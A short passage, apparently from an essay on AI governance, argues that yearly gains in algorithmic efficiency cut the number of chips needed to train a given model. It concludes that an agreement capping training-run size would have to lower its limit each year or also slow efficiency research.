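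As algorithms improve, training a given model takes fewer chips and becomes easier to hide. If efficiency tripled each year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take only about 1,200 in four years. An agreement that limited the size of training runs would have to lower the limit every year or also slow the research that makes smaller runs sufficient.
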